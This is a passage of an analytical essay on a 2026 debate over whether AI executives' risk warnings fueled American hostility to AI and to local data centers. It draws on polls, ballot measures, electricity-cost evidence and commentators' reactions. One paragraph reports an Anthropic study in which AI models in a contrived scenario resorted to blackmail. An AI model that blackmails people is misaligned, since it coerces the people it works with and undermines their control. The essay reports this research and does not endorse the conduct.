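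Responses to the question about speed look just as steady, but the two pollsters offered different answer choices. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16% chose "not sure", while almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll gave no opinion. If even a quarter of Pew's unsure respondents would have picked "too quickly" when pressed, Pew would have found 67% in February, slightly more than AP-NORC found in September. YouGov (2026) had found 71% in May, so together the polls don't suggest a rise.

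Fear of extinction may have risen, but the figures can't show by how much. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) described the October 2025 survey, in which 1,770 adults were asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the later figure, eight days after Coxon's post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the same day that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, possibly in the same poll. People more readily call something a moderate risk than call it likely. In the poll that Jain described, only 27% thought extinction likely, so two polls taken before the warning already differed by 26 points. A 10-point gap between polls could easily come from the wording.

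YouGov's polling suggests that Americans became more worried about AI in some way. The headline on its survey of September 18–21 was *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Democrats were the most worried, with 53% calling the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after the same week's warnings. So the warning may have made AI seem more dangerous to people without changing whether they thought it was good or bad for them. That would match the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which alarming headlines raised fear of catastrophe in particular.

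Other events besides Coxon's post happened between the polls. Details of the Hugging Face attack came out in August. In September, Amodei and leaders of other AI companies called for a slowdown, and Trump argued against it. Ortutay and Sanders noted that data centers had also become prominent in major political races as the midterms approached. Any or all of these events could have caused any increase in worry. The lack of a large increase in hostility is easier to interpret, because most of these events should have made people more negative about AI, yet the Quinnipiac figure did not rise.

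Baker could object that the warning came too late to matter, since most people whom warnings could turn against AI had already turned. He would probably be partly right, because when 55% of people already expect AI to do more harm than good, the remaining 45% include its strongest supporters, who are hard to persuade. The September test is therefore better evidence about the effect of one more warning than about the effect of all the warnings since 2023. It is still relevant to Baker's advice, which was about what Amodei should say from then on.

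It is also possible that the backlash made the warning popular, rather than the warning causing the backlash. Lichtenberg argued that Coxon's post spread much further than earlier posts making nearly the same argument because the public had changed. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centers were not yet a political issue, but by September 2026 large majorities opposed building one nearby. People who already resented the industry had a reason to share an insider's accusation against it. Lichtenberg also described an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Once Coxon's post was popular enough, its popularity helped it spread further. Its view count therefore can't show, by itself, that it turned Americans against AI.

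Politicians reacted much more strongly than the public did. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, who usually argues for beating China in AI, called the risks "scary as hell" and said guardrails were needed. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a briefing for other senators, and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for a way to shut down dangerous AI. In August, Baker had said the warnings spread hostility without producing regulation. The September warning had nearly the opposite effect, increasing the pressure for regulation while hardly changing the public's general opinion of AI. Neither this warning nor any other kind of message produced a federal law that fall.

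The public also seems to want AI controlled more than it wants AI gone. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These results are worse for a company that wants to build as fast as possible than for Anthropic, since Amodei had asked for roughly what respondents favored.

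### Would a more positive message help?

A hopeful message from Amodei would start at a disadvantage. Only 3% of Americans have a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and another 21% have some, so much of the audience would suspect a sales pitch. When Engagious tested a "techno-optimistic" script alongside its warnings, participants did not believe many of the script's claims about health, longevity, food and the economy. They also rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious wrote the script as the opposing side's case in research meant to promote safety rules, and a company trying to win people over might have written a better one.

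Amodei went further and wrote that most people find talk of curing cancer deceptive. The polls don't quite support this. CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI, and The Next Web cited a 2024 Pew survey in which 44% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care. Many people evidently believe in the medical benefits, even if they are skeptical when an AI company talks about them.

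That causes a different problem for Baker, because only 17% of the public in the same 2024 survey thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. A large share of Americans therefore already accepted the most appealing part of the hopeful message, the promise of medical progress, and still did not expect AI to be good for the country overall. Telling them more about medicine would mostly repeat what they believe. To change their minds, an AI company would have to say something convincing about jobs, and "AI multiplies what workers produce" is not very persuasive to workers who expect their employers to need fewer people.

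A positive campaign could still be worthwhile. In Pew's June poll, 37% of Americans were equally concerned and excited, and in Quinnipiac's September poll, 13% had no opinion on whether AI would do more good or harm. Those people may be open to persuasion, and a shift of 2 or 3 points could matter in a close local vote. AI companies could test this fairly cheaply by running hopeful advertisements in some randomly chosen cities, then polling those cities and others a month or two later. If opinion of AI improved only where the advertisements ran, Baker would have a much stronger case than he made in August.

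Amodei's alternative is to wait for results. According to Ma, he said Anthropic was doing more in biology and medicine and could already see "early glimmers" of what might become incredible results. His prediction that "actually curing cancer" would restore trust sounds reasonable, but so far AI has become useful to many people without becoming more popular. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points. In the October 2025 survey that SmarterArticles described, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, but 53% of all adults thought AI was likely to destroy humanity.

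Amodei could answer that a chatbot's help with emails is a small benefit, and that people would feel differently about a technology that saved a parent's life. Axios similarly described most people as finding AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer search engine. A cancer cure would probably improve Anthropic's reputation, but new treatments take years to reach patients, and a cure would not lower anyone's electricity bill or give a graduate a first job. As a more direct remedy, Platformer suggested that AI companies pay more of the costs that AI imposes on other people. The companies had started to do this by offering to cover increases in electricity rates and by funding worker retraining. The largest AI developers were also funding a $500 million effort to test wage insurance and other ways of helping people cope with AI. Platformer thought the costs were growing faster than these plans.

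Amodei's last argument was that being honest about risks damages trust no more than ignoring them, and may damage it less. This is probably right, given what Americans already believe. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. An executive who refused to discuss that possibility would not make them forget it, and would look ignorant or evasive. The argument would be weaker in a country where few people had thought about the danger, because a warning there would give most listeners a new fear.

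But Baker asked only for more emphasis on the benefits, and a speaker can do that without being dishonest. Amodei compared honesty with evasion, which made his position easier to defend. He also left out a problem that honesty creates for AI companies in particular. Axios observed that when an executive describes AI as a possible catastrophe, the obvious response is to ask why the company is racing to build it. Amodei's answer is that others would build it anyway and that a careful company should be among the leaders. That is unlikely to reassure someone who already suspects technology companies of looking for new ways to take advantage of people.

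## Why do Americans oppose data centers?

Seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data center in their area. Most give local and environmental reasons, such as water, electricity and noise, and a minority mention AI itself. Dislike of AI probably adds to the opposition in ways these answers don't capture. But residents were already stopping projects before Amodei made his best-known predictions, so those predictions can't have started the opposition.

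### How much opposition there is

In a March 2026 telephone poll of 1,000 adults, with a margin of error of 4 points, 71% opposed the construction of a data center in their area to support AI, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favor (Gallup, 2026). Only 53% opposed a local nuclear plant when asked in nearly the same words. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that opposition to a local nuclear plant had never risen above 63% since Gallup first asked about it in 2001.

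Opposition to data centers grew quickly. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) cited two polls of registered voters by Heatmap, a climate news outlet. In August 2025, voters split equally over having a data center near them. By May 2026, 21% supported it and 71% opposed it, so opposition had risen by at least 21 percentage points in nine months.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counts the data center projects that meet this opposition. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* reported that opponents blocked or delayed projects worth at least $156 billion in all of 2025. *Q1 2026* (2026) reported at least 75 more, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The pace slowed to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The number of active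 opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026).

The dollar figures are easy to misread. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, explained in 2025 that the group's researchers search local news, government filings, petitions and social media. They count a project as blocked if the authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws because of opposition, and as delayed if a lawsuit, a long review or local resistance upsets the schedule while the developer keeps trying. The report warned that blaming delays on opposition alone oversimplifies, because projects also wait for electricity, infrastructure and better market conditions.

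Blocked projects can also come back. A $14 billion project near Phoenix made up almost four-fifths of the blocked value in that first report. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 but by August had announced a similar project in the same area with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so its total for blocked projects didn't shrink. The list of delayed projects included a $3 billion project in Virginia that the county had already approved. These totals therefore measure how often opponents disrupt a developer's plans and overstate how much computing power the country loses.

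The count of groups has a similar problem. Data Center Watch counts groups that fight power lines or new power plants, and groups that want higher taxes on data centers. Its first report covered 28 states and found 142 groups, while the 833 groups were in 49 states. Some of the growth could come from looking in more places. Still, the rise from 396 to 833 happened within three months and fits the polls.

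### What voters and local governments did

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers and voted against data centers in 40 of them (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped developers, according to figures from the election website Ballotpedia (cited in Williams 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*). The 27 included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and six-month moratoriums in three Maine communities. Trapnell counted more complete bans in Ohio than Williams did, probably because some measures are hard to classify.

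Few of the votes Williams described were close. The ban in Alhambra, California, won about 82% of the vote, and the one in Edgewater, Florida, about 77%. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the measures took the side against data centers. Citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures, so opponents had already organized in most of these places. But 77% is not far above the 71% in national polls. Some of the questions, including several in Illinois, were only advisory.

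Several towns voted for conditions rather than bans. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on certain large developments, such as those needing at least 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry, Ohio, requires financial guarantees from some developers who ask for tax breaks. These measures suggest that people wanted protection from local harm, since a financial guarantee would do little to reassure a voter who mainly feared that AI would escape human control.

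Other places acted before anyone had proposed a data center there, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that lasts through 2031, citing its limited water supply. Officials in both places were responding to data centers in general rather than to a particular building's noise or a particular contract, and national news and arguments about AI could have influenced their opinions.

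### The reasons people give

In an April web survey, Gallup asked a panel of Americans to explain in their own words why they favored or opposed a local data center. Multiplying the share of opponents who gave each reason by 71%, the share of adults who were opposed, gives an estimate of the share of all adults who oppose one for that reason. The estimate is rough because the 71% comes from a different survey.

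| Reason for opposing | Share of opponents | Approximate share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive use of resources | 50% | 36% |
| Water use (part of resources) | 18% | 13% |
| Energy use (part of resources) | 18% | 13% |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% | 11% |
| Quality of life, such as traffic or loss of land | about 20% | about 14% |
| Economic costs, such as higher utility bills | about 20% | about 14% |

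Jones wrote that most of the remaining opposition came from general or specific concerns about AI. He listed these concerns after the groups of about 20%, so the share of opponents who named AI was probably no larger than that. That means at most about 14% of American adults oppose a local data center and give AI as a reason, and the true figure could easily be half as large. Either figure would include every complaint about AI, even those unrelated to Amodei's warnings, such as that chatbots give wrong answers.

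Records of local disputes contain even less about AI. Data Center Watch's first report summarized opponents' objections to the six projects it listed as blocked and the six largest it listed as delayed. Seven of the twelve summaries mention noise. Others mention property values, traffic, views, wildlife and a Civil War battlefield, and none mentions AI. However, these disputes took place before April 2025, and residents have good reason to raise only subjects that a zoning board can consider.

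Campaigns, which have more freedom to choose their subject, have also mostly talked about money. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted the "face of data centers in Ohio". A Republican campaign committee warned in August that data centers were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to Fortune (2026). Brown won the seat. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico had called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a research group's estimate that the exemption costs close to $3.3 billion. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans resented hearing there was no money for schools while data centers received billions.

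Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Bedayn, Levy and Bauer (2026), in *Trump keeps embracing data centers even as they become toxic*, found similar worries among voters of both parties. People feared higher bills, dry wells, noise and dirty air, and disliked giving tax breaks to the companies responsible.

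Secrecy makes these worries harder to answer. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents may not know who will use a building, how much water it needs or what the town promised in return. Data Center Watch's September briefing reported growing demands for disclosure, and some states have restricted the agreements. Anger at this secrecy fits Amodei's explanation for the backlash better than Baker's, because people who already suspect companies and governments of working against them will grow more suspicious when their questions go unanswered.

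### What those reasons can hide

People who oppose data centers because they dislike AI may not mention that dislike, even in an anonymous survey. People accept noise, traffic and heavy water use from things they value, such as a hospital. Someone who thinks AI is useless or harmful sees no benefit that could outweigh these problems, so when a pollster asks why they oppose a data center, they name the problems. They may answer "water" honestly, yet they might have accepted the same water use for something else.

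Warnings about jobs could have an especially strong effect of this kind. Among Americans who favor a local data center, 55% cite job opportunities, the most common reason. A developer's promise of jobs is less attractive to a parent who has heard that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office work. In June, Amodei himself blamed the backlash on economic anxieties about AI, but most of Gallup's respondents didn't give that reason.

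A survey experiment could show how much dislike of AI contributes to opposition to data centers. Researchers would describe the same building to all respondents, telling half that it will train AI and the other half that it will store bank records and family photos.

Gallup's breakdowns by age, party and sex allow cruder comparisons. Young adults have become more worried about AI than older ones, but they oppose a local data center at a similar rate, 74% of those under 35 compared with 69% of those 55 and over. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to be strongly opposed, by 56% to 39%, but the gap is almost the same for a nuclear plant, at 42% to 26%. Women are also more strongly opposed than men to both, and the difference is larger for nuclear plants. Views on AI can't explain the party and sex differences over nuclear plants, and the differences over data centers are roughly similar.

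Worry about the environment predicts opposition to data centers much better than worry about energy does. Among adults who worry about the quality of the environment, 78% oppose a local data center, compared with 52% of those who don't. The gap is much smaller for the cost and supply of energy: 73% of those who worry about it are opposed, compared with 65% of those who don't. Bills may matter more to the people organizers meet than to the public as a whole, or almost everyone may expect higher bills, including people who don't usually worry about energy.

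But the nuclear comparison is also the best hint that AI is part of the reason. The share of Americans who oppose a nearby data center is 18 percentage points higher than the share who oppose a nearby nuclear plant, even though data centers can't melt down. Some of that difference must come from what people get in return, since a nuclear plant produces electricity while a data center uses it. Some probably comes from dislike of AI, which Gallup's question mentioned by name.

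### Did a book's mistake turn people against data centers?

On the podcast, Baker blamed part of the opposition on a book that he said overstated water use by a factor of about 100,000. He apparently meant *Empire of AI* (2025) by the journalist Karen Hao. The book stated that a data center Google planned in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents. Hao had relied on a figure given in liters that should have been in cubic meters, which inflated the comparison by a factor of 1,000. Masley, who found the problem, put the total error at a factor of about 4,500, partly because the data center would probably not use all the water its permit allowed. Hao acknowledged and corrected the mistake.

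The error was very large, but Baker exaggerated it by a factor of at least 20. The error also can't explain much of the opposition. Only 18% of opponents mention water use, and probably no more than a few of them got the idea from a passage about Chile. Residents had already raised concerns about water use in local disputes in Virginia and Indiana in 2024, the year before the book came out.

Baker's claim is stronger if he means that people overestimate water use in general. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and its legislature's audit commission reported in 2024 that most of them use no more water than a large office building. A few use far more. Water use depends largely on the cooling system. Systems that recirculate the same water usually need more electricity than those that evaporate it, so developers can often reduce the strain on a town's water supply by using more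 power.

Where a data center is built matters at least as much as the technology it uses. American households use about 80 gallons of water per person each day, so the 500,000 gallons in Grove City's rule would supply roughly 6,000 people. That demand might barely affect a city next to one of the Great Lakes, but a county that depends on wells could run short in a dry summer, however small a share of the nation's water data centers use.

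### Do data centers raise electricity bills?

The *All-In* discussion also included the claim that data centers lower electricity prices. This can happen, because much of the cost of electricity is fixed. For example, if a utility spends $100 million a year on power plants and lines and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, its fixed costs are 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a new data center buys another half billion kilowatt-hours and connecting it adds $20 million a year in costs, the fixed cost falls to 8 cents for everyone. If it adds $80 million, because the utility has to build a power plant, the fixed cost rises to 12 cents. But if the data center pays the extra $80 million itself, other customers still pay 10 cents.

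Evidence exists for both outcomes. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that inflation-adjusted electricity prices tended to be lower in states where demand grew between 2019 and 2024. Many of those states had spare capacity, and demand was growing more slowly than it is now.

The opposite happened in PJM, the electricity market that covers Virginia, Ohio and all or part of eleven other states. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand is highest. Its independent monitor estimated that existing and expected data centers had added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for 2025 and 2026, more than half of the total. Utilities pass costs like these on to households, including many far from any data center.

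Virginia's audit commission found that data centers were paying their fair share under 2024 rates, but it still expected their growth to add between $14 and $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, not counting inflation. Everyone has to compete for a limited supply of electricity and help pay for new power plants, so data centers that pay their full share today can still raise their neighbors' bills later.

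Contracts can shift much of this risk back to the companies. In 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved rules requiring large new data centers in one utility's territory to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to twelve years, even if they use less. This protects households if a developer goes bankrupt or AI needs fewer chips than expected, but not if prices rise in PJM's auctions. Tech companies have also signed a voluntary pledge to shield consumers from higher bills, as Bedayn, Levy and Bauer reported, but residents can't enforce it.

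The podcast's claim is therefore true in some places and false in others, including the state where data centers were on the most ballots. Ohio residents have some reason to blame data centers for part of their bills, and a more hopeful message about AI would not lower those bills.

### Did a data center revive Ellendale?

The podcast also presented Ellendale, North Dakota, as a town revived by a data center. About 1,100 people lived there when the company Applied Digital started building a large campus. The story is plausible because the town is so small. Virginia's commission estimated that a typical data center employs as many as 1,500 workers at the height of construction but only about 50 once it is running. In Ellendale, 50 permanent jobs would be one for every 22 residents, a far larger share than in a city the size of Columbus, Ohio.

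Tax revenue varies just as widely. In the five Virginia localities with the most established data center industries, data centers supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. The share depends on the number of buildings, local tax rates and how much tax officials gave up to attract them. A town that waives most of the tax gets little revenue to offset the noise and traffic.

Ellendale also has advantages that most places lack. It is cold for much of the year, which reduces the need for cooling. North Dakota also produces more electricity than its power lines can easily carry, so a large customer there can use power that would otherwise be hard to sell. Baker and the hosts had a good example of what a data center can do for a town, but it is weak evidence of what one would do for a suburb of Columbus or Phoenix.

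The only vote on November 3 that favored the industry was also in North Dakota. Voters in Harwood, where Applied Digital has another data center project, rejected an extra review requirement for industrial developments. Perhaps they had seen benefits that voters elsewhere had only been promised. But this was a single town, and rejecting a review requirement is a weaker endorsement than voting for a project.

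### Is China behind the opposition?

Months before his August appearance, Baker told the hosts of *All-In* that it was starting to seem like there "might be a CCP-funded campaign", referring to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum made a similar claim in May. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that industry groups were asking Congress to investigate.

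China, or at least companies there, did try to influence the debate. OpenAI announced in June that it had banned a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers. The people behind the accounts pretended to be Americans and complained about energy demand and electricity costs. OpenAI thought they probably worked for a private firm with Chinese provincial governments as clients. But the posts attracted little attention, and Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, said the debate predated the operation. Both points are more believable coming from OpenAI, which needs data centers and would benefit if people blamed China for the opposition.

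A May report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes cryptocurrency, claimed that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American activist groups were also working against AI. But its author acknowledged to *The New York Times* that there was "organic opposition", according to a summary of PolitiFact's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence at Clemson University, found that Chinese state media spent most of its effort praising Chinese AI. Masley's review was a little more favorable to the theory. He accepted that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese government had funded fringe groups in the United States, and that they had helped block data centers in one or two places.

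Some accusations have been much weaker. The investor Kevin O'Leary, who was planning an enormous data center in Utah, said he had found two Chinese "cells" there. One, he said, was the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah, which he linked to millions of dollars of Chinese money. Its tax documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in previous years. O'Leary later agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size after the president of Utah's senate raised concerns.

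In June, President Trump rejected the claim that China was behind the opposition, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026). But in September, he told a Fox News host that many people called the opposition "a China PR thing".

A secret campaign is hard to rule out, and Linvill said he couldn't exclude quiet payments to influencers. But a few ineffective accounts and fringe groups can't explain 833 groups in 49 states, or 77% of the vote in small towns from Maine to Nevada. Even a successful campaign would have worked by talking about electricity bills, as the accounts OpenAI banned did, and people already had reasons to worry about their bills.

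### How much could risk warnings explain?

The timing is evidence against the idea that Amodei started the opposition to data centers. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a data center. In November 2024, residents of Warrenton, Virginia, voted out every council member who had backed one for Amazon. Data Center Watch had counted 142 opposition groups by March 2025, two months before Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs. In August, three months after the forecast, voters in the Heatmap poll were still evenly divided.

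Most of the growth came later, so warnings could have contributed to it. But opposition to data centers rose by at least 21 points in the nine months between the Heatmap polls, much faster than negative opinion of AI did in the Pew or Quinnipiac polls. If dislike of AI were the main cause, the two should have grown at more similar rates. During those months, developers were proposing more projects, electricity was becoming a political issue, and successful opponents in one town gave people in other towns an example to follow.

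An estimate generous to Baker would assume that dislike of AI explains the entire 18-point difference between opposition to data centers and opposition to nuclear plants, and that warnings by AI leaders caused a third of that dislike. Without any warnings, 65% of Americans would then oppose a local data center instead of 71%. If the vote against data centers in November had also been 6 points lower, it would still have averaged 71%. The one-third share is a guess, and it is probably high for all warnings combined and much too high for Amodei's alone. The 18-point difference is uncertain in both directions, since fear of accidents makes nuclear plants less popular.

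Six points could still decide a close vote. Data Center Watch reported that Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to ban data centers statewide. In Virginia, the county board approved the $3 billion project by three votes to two, though the report on that dispute mentions only noise, traffic and the environment.

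## How was Baker's criticism received?

Other investors and some Republican politicians agreed with Baker that gloomy AI leaders were hurting their own industry. Several journalists preferred Amodei's explanation, that people distrust AI companies, though some added that the companies had earned that distrust. The argument became much larger and angrier in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. By then its main targets were Coxon, AI safety groups and Amodei's latest essay, and Baker's post was no longer central.

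### Investors who agreed

The hosts of *All-In* gave Baker the most detailed support when they discussed Amodei's reply on August 21, six days after he made it. They didn't accept that Amodei had talked about benefits as much as risks, and they brought up his forecast about entry-level jobs, according to Summify's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026). Sacks said Anthropic had planned the forecast to get as much media attention as possible and that nothing since had borne it out, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026).

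Amodei gave his forecast up to five years to come true, so nobody could fairly call it wrong after fifteen months. Sacks may well be right that Anthropic planned the publicity, but planning a warning doesn't make it insincere. Health departments also plan how they announce an outbreak.

Sacks also accused Anthropic of designing a study to get frightening results. Its researchers had put AI models in an invented situation where some of them resorted to blackmail, and the company later discussed the results on *60 Minutes*. Sacks said the researchers had used more than 200 prompts to get that result. A contrived test can still be useful because it shows what a model might do under pressure. But viewers who hear about the blackmail but not the pressure will probably overestimate the danger, so Sacks's complaint was reasonable as a criticism of the publicity, even if the research was sound.

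The hosts were less consistent about why voters oppose data centers. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had just restricted them, and Jason Calacanis and Chamath Palihapitiya blamed "doomerism" among voters. But both also said that voters see data centers as a way for a rich elite to take wealth from everyone else. Palihapitiya cited René Girard, a French thinker who argued that troubled societies unite by blaming a scapegoat. Palihapitiya thought people who could no longer afford housing or health care were blaming technology billionaires in this way. He also complained that Silicon Valley had given up its ideals to get rich.

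A voter can resent billionaires without having heard any warning about AI, so this second explanation is much closer to Amodei's "crisis of trust" than to Baker's argument. Palihapitiya held a version of it before Baker's post. Malik (2026) reported in *'SPAC King' Chamath Palihapitiya* that he said in June that the leading AI companies had undermined public trust in AI.

The hosts' remedy also combined the two positions. In line with Baker's advice, they praised Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia as good spokesmen for AI, and gave Sam Altman credit for admitting that he had been too negative about jobs. They also suggested that technology leaders pay for affordable housing and trade schools, which would arrive sooner than a cure for cancer. That proposal is closer to Amodei's view that only real benefits will win people over.

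More cheerful spokesmen may not help much. In a CNBC poll reported by Common Dreams, more than two-thirds of Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust leading technology executives, including Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Altman and Musk, to expand the use of AI responsibly. Young adults are unusually worried about AI, so older people might be more trusting. The poll also can't show how much less people would trust Zuckerberg if he talked like Amodei. But years of optimism had evidently not won Zuckerberg or Huang this group's trust.

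Huang had continued his own dispute with Amodei that June by calling the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). If he meant Amodei's forecast, he left out that it was limited to entry-level office jobs.

### Zuckerberg's essay

Zuckerberg published his essay on AI before Baker's post, which cited it, so the essay was not a response to the dispute. In *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, Wilkins (2026) quotes him calling it "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom". Wilkins took the line as a likely jab at Amodei, though Zuckerberg wrote "many" and the description also fits Altman and Musk.

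Baker was concerned about the warnings' effect on public opinion, whereas Zuckerberg found it odd that the people giving them keep working on AI. Amodei's usual defense is that others would build the technology anyway. This addresses Zuckerberg's complaint if Anthropic really is more careful than the other developers, but it doesn't address Baker's, because a warning can frighten people even if the speaker has good reasons to keep working on AI.

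Zuckerberg promised that everyone could share in the abundance AI creates. Wilkins thought Meta's behavior undercut this message because its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had recently berated an employee. A single outburst is weak evidence about how Meta will share AI's benefits. But workers who wonder how AI will affect them probably pay more attention to how a company treats its staff than to a 6,500-word essay.

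### Republicans worried about Ohio

Four days after Amodei's reply, the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns sent a private memo to leading AI companies. Isenstadt (2026) obtained the memo and reported on it in *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive*. In it, the committee warned that data centers could cost Senator Jon Husted his seat in Ohio, and that politicians across the country "will not go near the next one" if he lost, which he later did.

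Like Baker, the committee wanted the companies to improve public opinion quickly. But in the passages Isenstadt quoted, it asked them to explain "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one", which is quite different from talking about medical breakthroughs. A speech about curing cancer doesn't answer an Ohio voter's question about who will pay for a new power line. Amodei is not the obvious person to answer it either, because the answer depends on contracts between utilities, developers and towns.

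Isenstadt's own reporting gives Baker more support. AI executives and senior Republicans told Axios that, according to their internal polls, data centers had become a proxy for how people feel about AI in general. Isenstadt also wrote that residents were directing their anxiety about losing jobs to AI at local data centers. If so, forecasts like Amodei's may have influenced some opponents who talk about water or noise. But the executives and Republicans also had an interest in treating the problem as one of feelings, since changing those would cost less than lowering electricity rates.

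Several technology companies were already preparing media campaigns when the memo arrived. Much of the industry was therefore about to try what Baker recommended, which Amodei had told him would fail.

### Writers who agreed with Amodei about trust

In TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*, Benedict Collins agreed almost completely with Amodei about the cause of the backlash but criticized the industry much more harshly. He argued that AI has a crisis of trust because it can't be trusted, and asked whether people were wrong to suspect companies and governments in the way Amodei had described.

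Much of his evidence came from policing. Flock sells AI cameras that track license plates across the United States to help police find suspects, but some officers have used them to follow former partners. Some automated traffic systems have sent tickets to the wrong drivers, who then had to prove their innocence. Neither problem is related to predictions of catastrophe. Better rules about who may search the camera records would help these people more than a change in Amodei's tone would.

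Collins also described a private event where a speaker predicted that AI would eliminate up to half of the world's jobs within ten years and bring enormous power and wealth to the best-placed companies. Senior managers in the audience applauded. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests a problem with Baker's claim. Even if Amodei stopped predicting mass job loss, people selling AI to companies would still have a reason to do so, because the prediction appeals to employers, and workers would hear about it.

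Collins was also unimpressed by Amodei's hopeful version. He called the phrase about AI multiplying output "corporate word salad" for getting more work out of people without paying them more. He also wrote that Amodei had predicted the loss of 50% of white-collar jobs, leaving out "entry-level" just as Ma had. Even writers who agreed with Amodei were therefore repeating the exaggerated forecast.

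Kahn also took Amodei's side, though mostly on regulation. He reported that the exchange set off a long argument on X between Amodei's critics and defenders. It became "a referendum on doomerism", according to the unsigned episode notes for This Week In AI.

### Critics of both men

Wilkins, who writes for the technology site Futurism, thought the executives were all mistaking public anger for a communications problem that a little "razzle-dazzle" could solve. In his view, people were angry because AI was making their lives worse for the benefit of a few powerful companies. WIRED's *Silicon Valley Doesn't Get Why You Hate AI* made a similar argument. According to its summary, technology leaders were "posting through it".

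This criticism fits Baker and Zuckerberg better than it fits Amodei, who had already rejected a marketing campaign. But Wilkins had a point about the word "trust". An executive who says that people don't trust his industry can make their hostility sound like a mood left over from earlier scandals. Someone who lives beside a noisy data center would still object to the noise even if she trusted the company.

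The economist Dean Baker (2026) raised a different objection in *The Big Whine*, which was about the September warnings, not Gavin Baker's post. He compared AI companies to a fertilizer maker that discovers its product could kill millions of people, issues a warning and keeps the factory running. He argued that Musk, Altman and Amodei would shut their companies down if they believed their warnings, and that since they had not, readers should ask how they profited from them.

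The fertilizer comparison leaves out competition. If one maker closes and its rivals sell the same poison, just as many people die. Amodei makes roughly this argument for staying in business, but it depends on Anthropic making the whole industry safer, which outsiders can't easily check. Dean Baker and Gavin Baker both disliked the warnings, but Dean Baker thought Amodei should act on his fears, while Gavin Baker thought he should spend less time describing them.

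Policy writers who favor strong safety rules objected to Amodei for a different reason. Zvi Mowshowitz and Shakeel Hashim spent much of the fall criticizing Anthropic's draft bill as too weak, and a more positive tone would not have resolved that complaint.

### Irresponsible or organized?

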